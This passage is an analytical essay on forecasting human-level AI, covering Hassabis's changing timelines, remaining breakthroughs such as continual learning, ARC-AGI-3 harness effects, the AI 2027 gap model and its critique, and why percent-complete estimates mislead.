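Memory and continual learning have held up best as missing breakthroughs. *What is missing from ChatGPT / GPT-4?* (2023), a blog post from the same month, also listed them first. Part of the complaint was that GPT-4 could take in at most 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, too few for a large codebase. Engineers have largely solved that part, since many current models accept several hundred thousand tokens or more, but the models still don't learn anything lasting from what they read.

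Multi-step reasoning, by contrast, needed one new method, which arrived about 18 months after the list. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) attributed GPT-4's mistakes in school mathematics to what looked like foundational limits of its design. Two years later a Google DeepMind model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Observer, 2026). Bubeck's team had already noticed that GPT-4 miscounted the primes between 150 and 250 when it answered without any working, but counted them correctly when it listed them first. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that it had trained to write out long working before answering, and other companies followed.

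The same method only partly solves planning. Bubeck's team also asked GPT-4 for a poem whose last line repeated the words of the first in reverse order. It began with "I heard his voice across the crowd", which makes no sense backwards, and could not change that line when it reached the end. A model with room for rough working can try several first lines, but more room for rough working is not enough for a project that lasts for weeks.

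### Hassabis's items and his dates

In a January 2026 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He allowed that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but said that if pushed, he would bet on needing new ones. He was sure that large models trained on broad data would be a key component of AGI, and disagreed with LeCun's view that they are a dead end.

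| Date of statement | Time to AGI | Implied years | What he said was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 | – |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 | Continual learning, memory, efficient context windows, long-term reasoning and planning |
| February 2026 | 5 to 8 years | 2031 to 2034 | Continual learning, long-term planning, consistency |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within 5 years | By 2031 | Continual learning, long-term planning, memory, consistency |
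| About June 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 | – |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 | – |

The February row comes from Business Standard, the April row from The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, and the June row from Marcus (2026), *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. Tom's Guide gives the first and last dates. In the nine months from January to October, the middle of Hassabis's range moved more than four years earlier, from mid-2033 to the spring of 2029.

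On the public evidence, his list barely changed over the same period, even though his date moved. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, but still treats the problems he named in April as unsolved. These positions can be consistent, since someone can expect a solution before it works. AI systems may also be speeding up the research. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Hassabis as head of DeepMind in August, attributed the laboratory's faster progress to such self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

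Two other explanations are possible. Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology seriously. His goal may also have become slightly easier. In January he required everything human minds can do, including creating a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. The accounts of the October interview mention only cognitive abilities. He still wants a test of scientific originality. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports a version in which a system that knows nothing after 1911 has to come up with general relativity. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes one in which the system starts with the knowledge of 1901 and has to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

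Hassabis's dates have not always moved in one direction. In May 2023 he already thought human-level AI could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*). In April 2026 he said DeepMind was "pretty much on track" with co-founder Shane Legg's 2010 forecast that AGI would take twenty years. That forecast pointed to 2030, just outside the range Hassabis had given in January. Marcus prefers the January estimate and thinks AGI won't arrive this decade.

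### One breakthrough, several, or none

Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott give the clearest count of the breakthroughs remaining. Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, went through the areas where GPT-5 lost points and sorted the remaining work into ordinary research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" about as large as the first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts as large as the transformer trained on vast amounts of text. He and Hiscott concluded that continual learning needs one standard breakthrough and that the rest needs only ordinary research and engineering. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

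Some of the gaps they expect ordinary work to close were narrowing quickly. On a set of spatial reasoning problems, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. Intuitive physics showed no such trend, and models had done little better than guessing on IntPhys 2. The main reason for optimism there was that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. LeCun expects that closing this gap will take a new kind of model. If he is right, the count of remaining breakthroughs rises to at least two.

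Others did not say how many breakthroughs remained. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He named continual learning among several problems he considered difficult but solvable. A month later Ilya Sutskever told Patel that the years of simply scaling up were over and that the field had returned to an "age of research". He expected a machine that learns like a person to arrive in five to 20 years.

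In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about method rather than timing, although people often cite the figure as evidence that AGI is far off. Hassabis leans toward the majority's view, yet his predicted date for AGI is one of the earlier ones. The answers also depend on what respondents counted as a current approach, because training models to reason was only months old when the survey came out.

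Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is the most prominent of those who doubt that a major new idea is needed. According to Khoja and Hiscott, he said in August 2025 that many ideas "very close to the ideas we have now" might solve continual learning. In February 2026 he told Patel that continual learning might not be a barrier at all. He thinks large models may not need to learn on the job as people do, because they already know so much and can take in so much text about the job at hand. If so, a human-level machine can do without continual learning, just as machines turned out not to need a body to use words.

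As in Cremer's interviews, the disagreement is mostly about how hard the remedy will be. The counts are also a poor guide to dates. When Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, he expected it to need one or two more breakthroughs, and no one has since reported finding them.

### What continual learning still lacks

A language model's abilities are stored in billions of adjustable numbers, which companies freeze before releasing the model. If a user explains her firm's filing system to the model, the explanation goes into the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. The numbers are unchanged when the session ends.

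Engineers can keep training the model, but this causes *catastrophic forgetting*. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers. When they then taught it to add two, it soon began to get the first sums wrong. The same connections stored both sets of sums, so any change that improved the new answers could spoil the old ones.

Researchers have reduced forgetting by mixing old examples in with the new, by penalising changes to connections that matter for earlier skills, and by training a small add-on while leaving the original network unchanged. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) cites a study of forgetting by Damjan Kalajdzievski, who trained add-ons of different sizes. He found that the better a model learned the new material, the more it forgot, and that neither using a smaller add-on nor stopping training earlier avoided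 this trade-off.

In June 2025, a group at MIT reported one of the more promising results. Their system, SEAL, writes its own study notes on a passage and then trains on them. After this training, it correctly answered 47% of questions about the passage without looking at it, compared with about 33% when it trained on the passage alone. But as it studied one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also cites GradMem, a 2026 method that uses training steps to write a text into memory while the model is in use.

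Hassabis points out that DeepMind's AlphaZero kept learning from its own games. But games have fixed rules and a clear winner. He told Kantrowitz that nobody had yet found a way for a large general model to change itself through use.

### Memory and long plans

Most products avoid the problem by storing memories outside the model. MemGPT, a design from 2023, treats the context window like a computer's working memory and a database like its disk. When the window fills up, the model saves selected information to the database, then later searches it and copies the relevant notes back. This works well for facts such as a user's name or the details of an earlier order. It works less well for skills such as accounting, because written advice like "check the totals twice" isn't enough to teach them.

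The stored facts also have to change when the world does. Akinrele and colleagues cite Belief-R, which tests whether models withdraw a conclusion when new information calls for it, an ability McCarthy called nonmonotonic reasoning. Models often failed to do this, and those that were better at revising beliefs also tended to revise them when they should not have.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026) explains that a long task, a long context window and a long memory are separate things. A system can have a very large window and remember nothing the next day. It can finish a long task with a small window if the surrounding software keeps summarising the work so far.

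Long jobs are hard mainly because errors add up. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices a mistake, its chance of completing 100 steps is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If a single error ruins the task, a system that is 99.9% reliable at each step has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-step task, but only about a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-step one. A system that can correct its own mistakes does much better, so consistency and planning are hard to score separately.

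Engineers have responded by having models divide a goal into smaller tasks, try several approaches and go back when one fails. According to OpenAI results reported by Business Standard, GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, in about 40 minutes each, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7% in about 75 minutes each. But in the same results, Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which requires automating a whole workflow. People still give these systems their goals, and Akinrele and colleagues count the ability to form goals and keep pursuing them over long periods as a separate gap.

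### ARC-AGI-3 and the missing notes

Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, show that whether a model seems to lack an ability can depend on its harness. The harness is the software that sends the model each new screen and passes the model's action back to the game.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two causes. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized earlier material instead of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to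 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored only 48%, because the score depends on how few actions a player needs as well as on finishing.

ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other one, the Provider Adapter, also keeps its hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. These are some of the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

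| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result on the standard harness. That run cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the maximum setting. The Strands Agents software project claims a larger gain for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95% with the project's own harness, but the two scores come from different test conditions.

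Part of Sol's failure came from a design choice in the test, though someone who had seen only its 7.8% score could reasonably have concluded that language models cannot learn the rules of a new game. ARC Prize made that choice because it wanted to compare every company's models under the same conditions, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. People taking the test, however, do remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

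The software explains only part of the difference. Sol reached 38.3% with similar settings, though on a different set of games, so Astra is also a much better player. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the popular comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% mixes the effects of the software and the model. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing far more actions than people, but with the adapter Astra used fewer than the median human player on 96% of levels.

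The adapter gives the model memory within a task by preserving its reasoning from one move to the next. It does not change the model itself, so it does not provide the lasting learning that Hassabis and the others list as missing.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Most of these lists don't include a time estimate for each item. One exception is the forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. It estimated when companies would have a "superhuman coder", a system that does the programming for AI research as well as the best engineers, but much faster and in many copies. This is a narrower goal than human-level AI.

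The method, called "benchmarks and gaps", starts with the date on which AI saturates RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks that experts work on for about eight hours. The forecasters expected saturation in 2026. They then listed what such a system would still lack and estimated how long each gap would take to close once the previous one had closed. The last column gives Lifland's median estimates, rounded to whole months.

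| Gap | What the system must still learn to do | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete projects that take people much longer | 18 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in very large codebases | 3 |
| Feedback loops | Manage without tests that show whether the work is right | 6 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that affect each other | 1 |
| Specialisation | Master skills particular to leading AI companies | 2 |
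| Cost and speed | Do all this cheaply and fast enough | 7 |
| Other gaps | Anything the list has missed | 6 |

The estimates add up to 43 months, which would put the superhuman coder in late 2029 or 2030. The model's assumption that AI would speed up the research along the way shortened this, bringing Lifland's median to around 2028. He also gave wide ranges, from a couple of months to more than a decade for the first gap alone.

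In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique. He argued that the benchmark did little of the work, since most of the time came from the gaps, and that their lengths were mainly guesses. The largest gap also relied on the assumption behind the team's other, simpler forecast. There, the length of task that AI can handle keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, then *n* doublings take:

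4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) ÷ 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months

However many doublings are needed, the total time never exceeds 45 months, so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in under four years. The starting point therefore has little effect. A system that can do 15-minute tasks needs about 9.4 doublings to reach tasks of one working month, which take 28 months. A system that can do only 15-second tasks needs 15.3 doublings, which take 36 months. Starting with tasks one-sixtieth as long adds eight months, compared with 27 months if the doubling time stayed constant.

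Lifland accepted several of titotal's corrections and revised the model. He defended the accelerating curve by arguing that a system able to do everything people can do has no upper limit on the length of its tasks, so the trend must eventually bend upwards. That is a good reason to expect a bend eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend had begun by 2025 or that 10% is the right figure.

In December 2025 the team replaced both methods with a new model, which simulates how AI assistance, research and computing power affect one another. Its forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later than the old model's. The team attributed this mainly to expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated. The delay was almost as long as the time forecast for closing all seven gaps together, and it came from an assumption about speed that wasn't on the list of gaps.

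The gap list was still more useful than a count of breakthroughs alone, because titotal could find the step he disagreed with and calculate what difference it made. The weakest item on the list is the last, which allows six months for whatever nobody had thought of. For example, the list doesn't name continual learning, and it is hard to say whether a superhuman coder would need it.

### The "AGI era"

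On 3 September 2026 Greg Brockman closed the press briefing for Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios put in its headline. He had also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) reports that when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that no contract now depended on the term and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A declaration would therefore no longer raise the financial question it once did, or need a panel of experts to check it.

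Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Altman had said something similar a few days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, and Hassabis had objected in January to using the term that way. OpenAI's launch materials did not repeat Brockman's claim, but the launch page quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

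ARC Prize called Astra a step change but did not claim that the model was AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, and as efficiently. Its next tests may cover open-ended invention and systems that improve themselves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was also impressed, especially because Astra represented the games in a compact symbolic notation, an approach he had long recommended. He thought the main question was how well this would work outside such games.

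No breakthroughs remain by Brockman's personal standard. Seven weeks later, when Astra was already on the market, Hassabis still estimated that AGI was two to three years away.

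## Why estimates of percent complete go wrong

Mark Chen and Demis Hassabis know far more about their companies' research than outsiders do, but even an expert's honest estimate of how much work is left can be badly wrong. A percentage depends on what the estimator counts as finished and on how much work she thinks the whole project requires. To turn it into a date, she also has to estimate how fast the remaining work will go. A mistake in any of these can make human-level AI look closer or farther away than it is.

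### Totals that change

Suppose researchers list ten things a machine needs and have supplied six of them. By their own list, they are 60% of the way there. If they then discover eight more requirements, the same six are only 33% of the new total of 18. The same thing happened to Cyc between 1987 and 1989, when Lenat raised his total.

The total can also shrink if some items turn out to be unnecessary, just as having a body turned out to be unnecessary for using words. If none of the four unfinished items is needed, the work is already complete, though the researchers don't know it yet.

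### Unequal items and the 90% syndrome

Counting items gives each one the same weight. If nine of ten items take a year each and the tenth takes eleven years, a team that has finished the nine easy ones has completed 90% of the list but only 45% of the work. Bar-Hillel noticed this pattern in machine translation.

Software managers call a similar pattern the 90% syndrome. *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) defines it as a project reaching about 90% completion on schedule, then stalling and finishing after about twice the planned time. A senior manager at one company told Ford and Sterman that its products took 225% of the projected time on average, and added, "We can tell you how long it will take, plus or minus a project". Engineers at a semiconductor firm planned to finish a new chip in 34 weeks, but after 34 weeks they seemed to have done only 79% of the work. At the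 same pace, they would have needed nine more weeks. They took 47 more, because tests of two successive prototypes revealed faults that forced them to rework the design.

Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, used a computer simulation of a NASA software project to find the cause of the syndrome. He blamed two problems in combination. Managers underestimated the job, and they could not measure progress precisely because so little of it was visible. It makes sense that the two do more harm together. Managers who could see how much was finished would soon notice that their estimate was too low, and a crude measure of progress would do little damage if the estimate were right.

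*On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1990) shows how large the error can be, with figures from DE-A, a NASA project to write control software for a satellite.

| | Estimate at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the program | 16,000 instructions | 24,400 instructions |
| Labour | 1,100 man-days | 2,200 man-days |
| Duration | 320 working days | 380 working days |

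Programmers can't easily say what 45% of a program would look like, so they often divide the time spent by the time budgeted. On this project, that method would have given 90% after 990 man-days (990 ÷ 1,100), when the real share of the labour done was 45% (990 ÷ 2,200). Abdel-Hamid calls such status reports an echo of the original plan, since they contain no information about the program itself.

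Some of the finished work may also be faulty. Cooper (1993) writes in *The rework cycle* that a company may report a project as 90% complete when it has done only 70% of the real work, because nobody has yet discovered what needs redoing. Lists of missing abilities have the same problem, as the later doubts about the Winograd scores showed.

Software managers at least know what the finished program is supposed to do and can learn from thousands of completed projects, but people estimating progress toward human-level AI have neither advantage.

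### Changing speed

A field that has covered 1% of the distance and adds one percentage point a year has 99 years to go. If its total doubles every year instead, it reaches 64% after six years and passes 100% during the seventh. The latest percentage is 1% in both cases, so it can't show which pace applies. The formula *t*(1 − *f*)/*f* assumes a constant pace, so applying it to Claire Cardie's estimate of 20% for natural language gave a date about 70 years too late.

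Assuming that a rapid pace will last is just as risky. If a field covers 40% of the distance in its first decade, and half as much in each later decade as in the one before, it will have covered 60% after two decades, 70% after three and 75% after four, and it will never reach 80%.

### Items that depend on each other

Suppose three ingredients are missing, and each takes ten years to find on average. Suppose also that the chance of finding one in any year is the same however long researchers have been trying (an exponential wait). The total time then depends on how the three ingredients are related.

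| How the ingredients are related | Calculation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Work on each one can start only after the one before it | 10 + 10 + 10 | 30 years |
| Separate teams work on all three at once | 3⅓ + 5 + 10 | About 18 years |
| One advance supplies all three | 10 | 10 years |

In the middle row, three teams are searching at first, so the first success comes after 3⅓ years on average. The second takes five more years because only two teams are still searching, and the last takes another ten.

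A checklist would have three empty boxes in every case. Language models were close to the case in the last row, since by learning to predict text they also learned to translate, resolve pronouns and use much everyday knowledge, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. The planners of Strategic Computing, by contrast, underestimated the work because they scheduled the parts separately and expected them to fit together later. If fitting three parts together is a fourth problem that takes ten years, the total rises from 18 years to 28.

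### Definitions and interested estimators

A machine that does better than the median worker on eight of ten tasks, but better than the best specialists on only three, could be rated at 80% or 30% of human level, depending on which group it is compared with. A company that changed from the strict standard to the loose one could report a gain of 50 percentage points without improving the machine. Small differences in wording also matter, as the 2016 survey showed when it asked about occupations instead of tasks. Two people who agree on every test result can still get different totals if they average the results differently.

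Personal or company interests can distort the figure without anyone lying. Léon Dostert, for example, was forecasting the success of a project he helped to lead. Or suppose five researchers at a company honestly put progress at 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%. Their average is 50%, but if the company sends the most optimistic one to speak to reporters, the public hears 80%.

People also have reasons not to correct an old estimate. Abdel-Hamid quotes the software consultant Tom DeMarco, who noticed that managers often keep a figure they know to be wrong, because revising it makes them look bad and revising it again makes them look worse. Managers on the DE-A project realised that the program was growing, but for most of the design and coding they kept to the original schedule and hired more people instead of extending it. A critic known for doubting AI has a reason to give too low an estimate,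 such as 20%, and so does a scientist whose grant depends on the problem being unsolved.

An estimate can affect the outcome. Abdel-Hamid argues that different estimates create different projects, because managers use the schedule to decide how many people to hire. Similarly, investors who believe a company is 80% of the way to AGI may give it money that speeds up the remaining work.

### How long a few breakthroughs take

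Someone who counts the remaining breakthroughs doesn't need a percentage, but still needs to know how often breakthroughs happen. In a simple model, *k* of them remain, they come one at a time, and the average rate is λ (lambda) a year. Each wait is independent of the others. Then:

average total wait = *k*/λ

standard deviation = √*k*/λ

The standard deviation measures how far the actual wait typically is from the average. If breakthroughs come once every ten years on average, λ is 0.1. Two breakthroughs then take 20 years on average, with a standard deviation of about 14 years. The table gives other results for the same rate.

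| Breakthroughs remaining | Average wait | Standard deviation | Chance of finishing within 10 years | Chance of needing over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 63% | 2% |
| 2 | 20 years | 14 years | 26% | 9% |
| 5 | 50 years | 22 years | 0.4% | 63% |
| 1, 2 or 5, equally likely | 27 years | 24 years | 30% | 25% |

Even a forecaster who knew that exactly two breakthroughs remained could say little about the date. Both would have a 9% chance of arriving within five years and the same chance of taking more than 40. In the last row, the forecaster also doesn't know how many breakthroughs remain, and the standard deviation is nearly as large as the average.

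The rate of breakthroughs is no easier to establish than their number. Hassabis's January 2026 estimates imply roughly one every five years. That is close to the recent rate if we count only the rise of deep learning around 2012, the transformer in 2017 and the first reasoning models in 2024. Adding training with human ratings, or leaving out the reasoning models, would change the rate.

Counting breakthroughs more finely also makes the forecast look more precise, although nobody has learned anything. Suppose somebody splits each of the two remaining breakthroughs into two smaller ones, which come twice as often. The average wait for all of them is still 20 years, but the standard deviation falls from 14 years to 10.

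The waits are probably not independent. One breakthrough can shorten later waits by supplying tools or attracting money and researchers, and AI systems may themselves speed up the work. But if the first breakthrough takes thirty years, the problems are probably harder than people thought, and the second is likely to be slow too.

This last kind of dependence makes the range much wider. Suppose two breakthroughs remain, and the rate is equally likely to be one every five years or one every twenty. The average wait is then 25 years, with a standard deviation of about 25 years, compared with 14 when the rate was known to be one every ten years.

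### Davidson's method without ingredients

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson tried to forecast AGI without using a percentage or a list of steps. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI became a field, and has since heard only how much effort researchers put in each year and that they have not yet built AGI. He asked how likely this person should think it is that AGI will be built by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person, at no greater cost.

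In the basic version, as Epoch AI explains in a visual guide, each calendar year is a trial with the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is. The French mathematician Laplace had a rule for such problems. It starts with a 50% chance that the first trial succeeds, so it would have given researchers a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years of starting. Davidson replaced the 50% with a starting chance of 1/*N*, which the user chooses. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is:

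1 ÷ (*N* + *n*/*v*)

The number *v*, which he called the number of virtual successes, controls how fast failures lower the estimate. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly used 1.

His main example has a starting chance of 1/300. By the end of 2020 he counted 64 failures, so the chance for the following year was 1 ÷ (300 + 64), or 1/364. To get the chance of AGI by 2036, one first multiplies together the chances of failing in each of the next 16 years:

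363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 96%

That leaves a chance of about 4% that researchers succeed. Other starting chances give these results:

| Chance in the first year | Time needed for a 50% chance, as seen in 1956 | Yearly chance after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 1/164 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 1/364 | 4% |
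| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

Sixty-four years without AGI lower a starting chance of 1/300 by less than a fifth, so that record should not make anyone who expected AGI to be hard from the beginning much more pessimistic. In this framework, a very low probability of AGI by 2036 has to come mainly from a belief that AGI would probably take hundreds of years or more.

The starting chance matters more than anything else in the calculation, and choosing it requires judgement. For guidance, Davidson listed 11 major successes in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years, but a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed. He also cited data showing that mathematicians resolve about one in 170 famous conjectures a year. He considered all of these arguments fairly weak.

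What counts as a trial is also disputable. His central estimate for 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' labour, and 15% when he counted computing power. The last two were higher because labour and computing power were growing quickly. His overall estimate was 8%, and he thought anything from 1% to 18% was plausible.

The most serious objection is that the method ignores how good AI systems are. Davidson acknowledged this and meant his result only as a starting point for people to combine with other evidence. He calculated that if 2025 ended without AGI, his 8% would fall to 4.6%. By his definition it did, so someone who used only this method would have become less confident over the years in which language models learned to converse, write programs and win a gold medal in mathematics. For the same reason, his near-term forecasts were too high in 2021,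 when he could see that existing systems were far from AGI but the calculation could not include this.

Davidson also tested versions in which AGI needs several ingredients. He assumed that success with one gives no evidence about the difficulty of the others, which he called fairly unrealistic. Requiring two ingredients raised the 4.2% in his main example to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raised it to 6.9%. The figure rose because he kept the chance of AGI within the first century the same, and requiring more ingredients moves some of that chance from the early decades to the later ones. He also made no assumption about how many ingredients researchers had already found. Assuming that several are still missing may lower the figure, but it requires counting them, which the method was supposed to avoid.

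### When a percentage works

Davidson accepts that percentages are useful when people can measure the fraction they have completed and how fast it is growing. His example is the number of transistors on a chip, which rose fairly steadily for decades. A forecaster could extend the trend to predict when it would pass some threshold.

The Human Genome Project is closer to a roadmap because it had a defined end. It started in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years. Laboratories knew the approximate total and could measure how many letters they had read, how fast they were reading more, and at what cost. Ray Kurzweil, who likes to use the project as an example of exponential growth, told Fortune that only 1% was done after seven years and that critics thought the goal impossible. At a constant pace the remaining 99% would have taken 693 years, but at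 one doubling a year it would take less than seven. The project announced its finished sequence in April 2003, about six years later.

Progress was less steady than Kurzweil's story suggests, since most of the first draft of the genome was produced in about 15 months, ending in 2000. But the story still shows that the critics misjudged the speed of the work. The 1% was a sound measurement, and anyone who knew how fast the laboratories were expanding could have used it to make a reasonable forecast.

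The project also published goals that people could check. *Human Genome Project Results*, from NHGRI, the American institute that led the public effort, lists each goal with its result and the date. One goal was to sequence the complete genomes of four much-studied organisms, including a fruit fly and a roundworm, and researchers had done this by April 2003. Another was to "develop genomic-scale technologies". Several inventions met that goal, but nobody could have called it 60% complete while the work was under way.

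Even the percentage of the genome that had been sequenced depended on the denominator. In April 2003 Francis Collins, who headed NHGRI, told The Scientist that the sequence covered 99% of the gene-containing DNA. About 400 gaps remained in that part. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project* gives the share of the whole genome as over 90%, as close to complete as the technology of the time allowed. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the first might have thought that almost nothing was left to sequence.

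The remaining letters were also much harder to read. Hartley (2022) explains in *The Human Genome Project pieced together only 92% of the DNA* that many of the gaps were in repetitive regions, which were too confusing to put in order, like jigsaw pieces that show only blue sky. Scientists filled the gaps in May 2021 and published the complete genome in March 2022. The last 8% took 18 years. It would have taken just over one year at the average pace of the first 92%, which took 13 years.

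The missing 8% of the genome hardly mattered for most purposes, because researchers could use the other 92% without waiting for it. A geneticist studying one gene, for example, doesn't need the repetitive regions elsewhere. It is less clear that 92% of human-level AI would be as useful, because a machine that lacks only a lasting memory may be unable to do many jobs at all.

A percentage in AI can meet the same conditions if it measures something narrower than progress to human-level AI. A fixed benchmark has a known number of questions, and a published list of jobs like Nilsson's has a known number of jobs, so the share that a system can do has a known total. Forecasters can extrapolate such a percentage, and later results can prove them wrong. They make a mistake when they treat it as the share of the distance to human-level AI that researchers have covered.

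### What a checklist is still good for

The best defence of checklists is that they can show where the bottleneck is, even if they can't show when the work will end. Suppose a job has four parts, and a machine gets three of them right 99% of the time but the fourth only 20% of the time. If every part has to succeed and the failures are unrelated, the machine finishes the job in about 19% of attempts:

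0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.20 ≈ 19%

Making the first three parts perfect would raise this only to 20%, while improving the fourth from 20% to 90% would raise it to 87%. An engineer with this list knows what to work on next, whether the improvement takes a month or ten years. GPT-5's profile was useful in the same way, because it showed a memory problem that the total hid. A list of gaps also shows people where they disagree, as in titotal's critique of *AI 2027*.

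A system may not need an ability that a checklist marks as missing, or it may manage with a substitute. The most direct way to check is to supply the ability and see how much the results improve. OpenAI did something like this on ARC-AGI-3 when it let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning. Nobody can run the same check on continual learning yet, because no version of it works well enough in a large general model. Until one does, Amodei's suggestion that such models can manage without it will be hard to confirm or refute.
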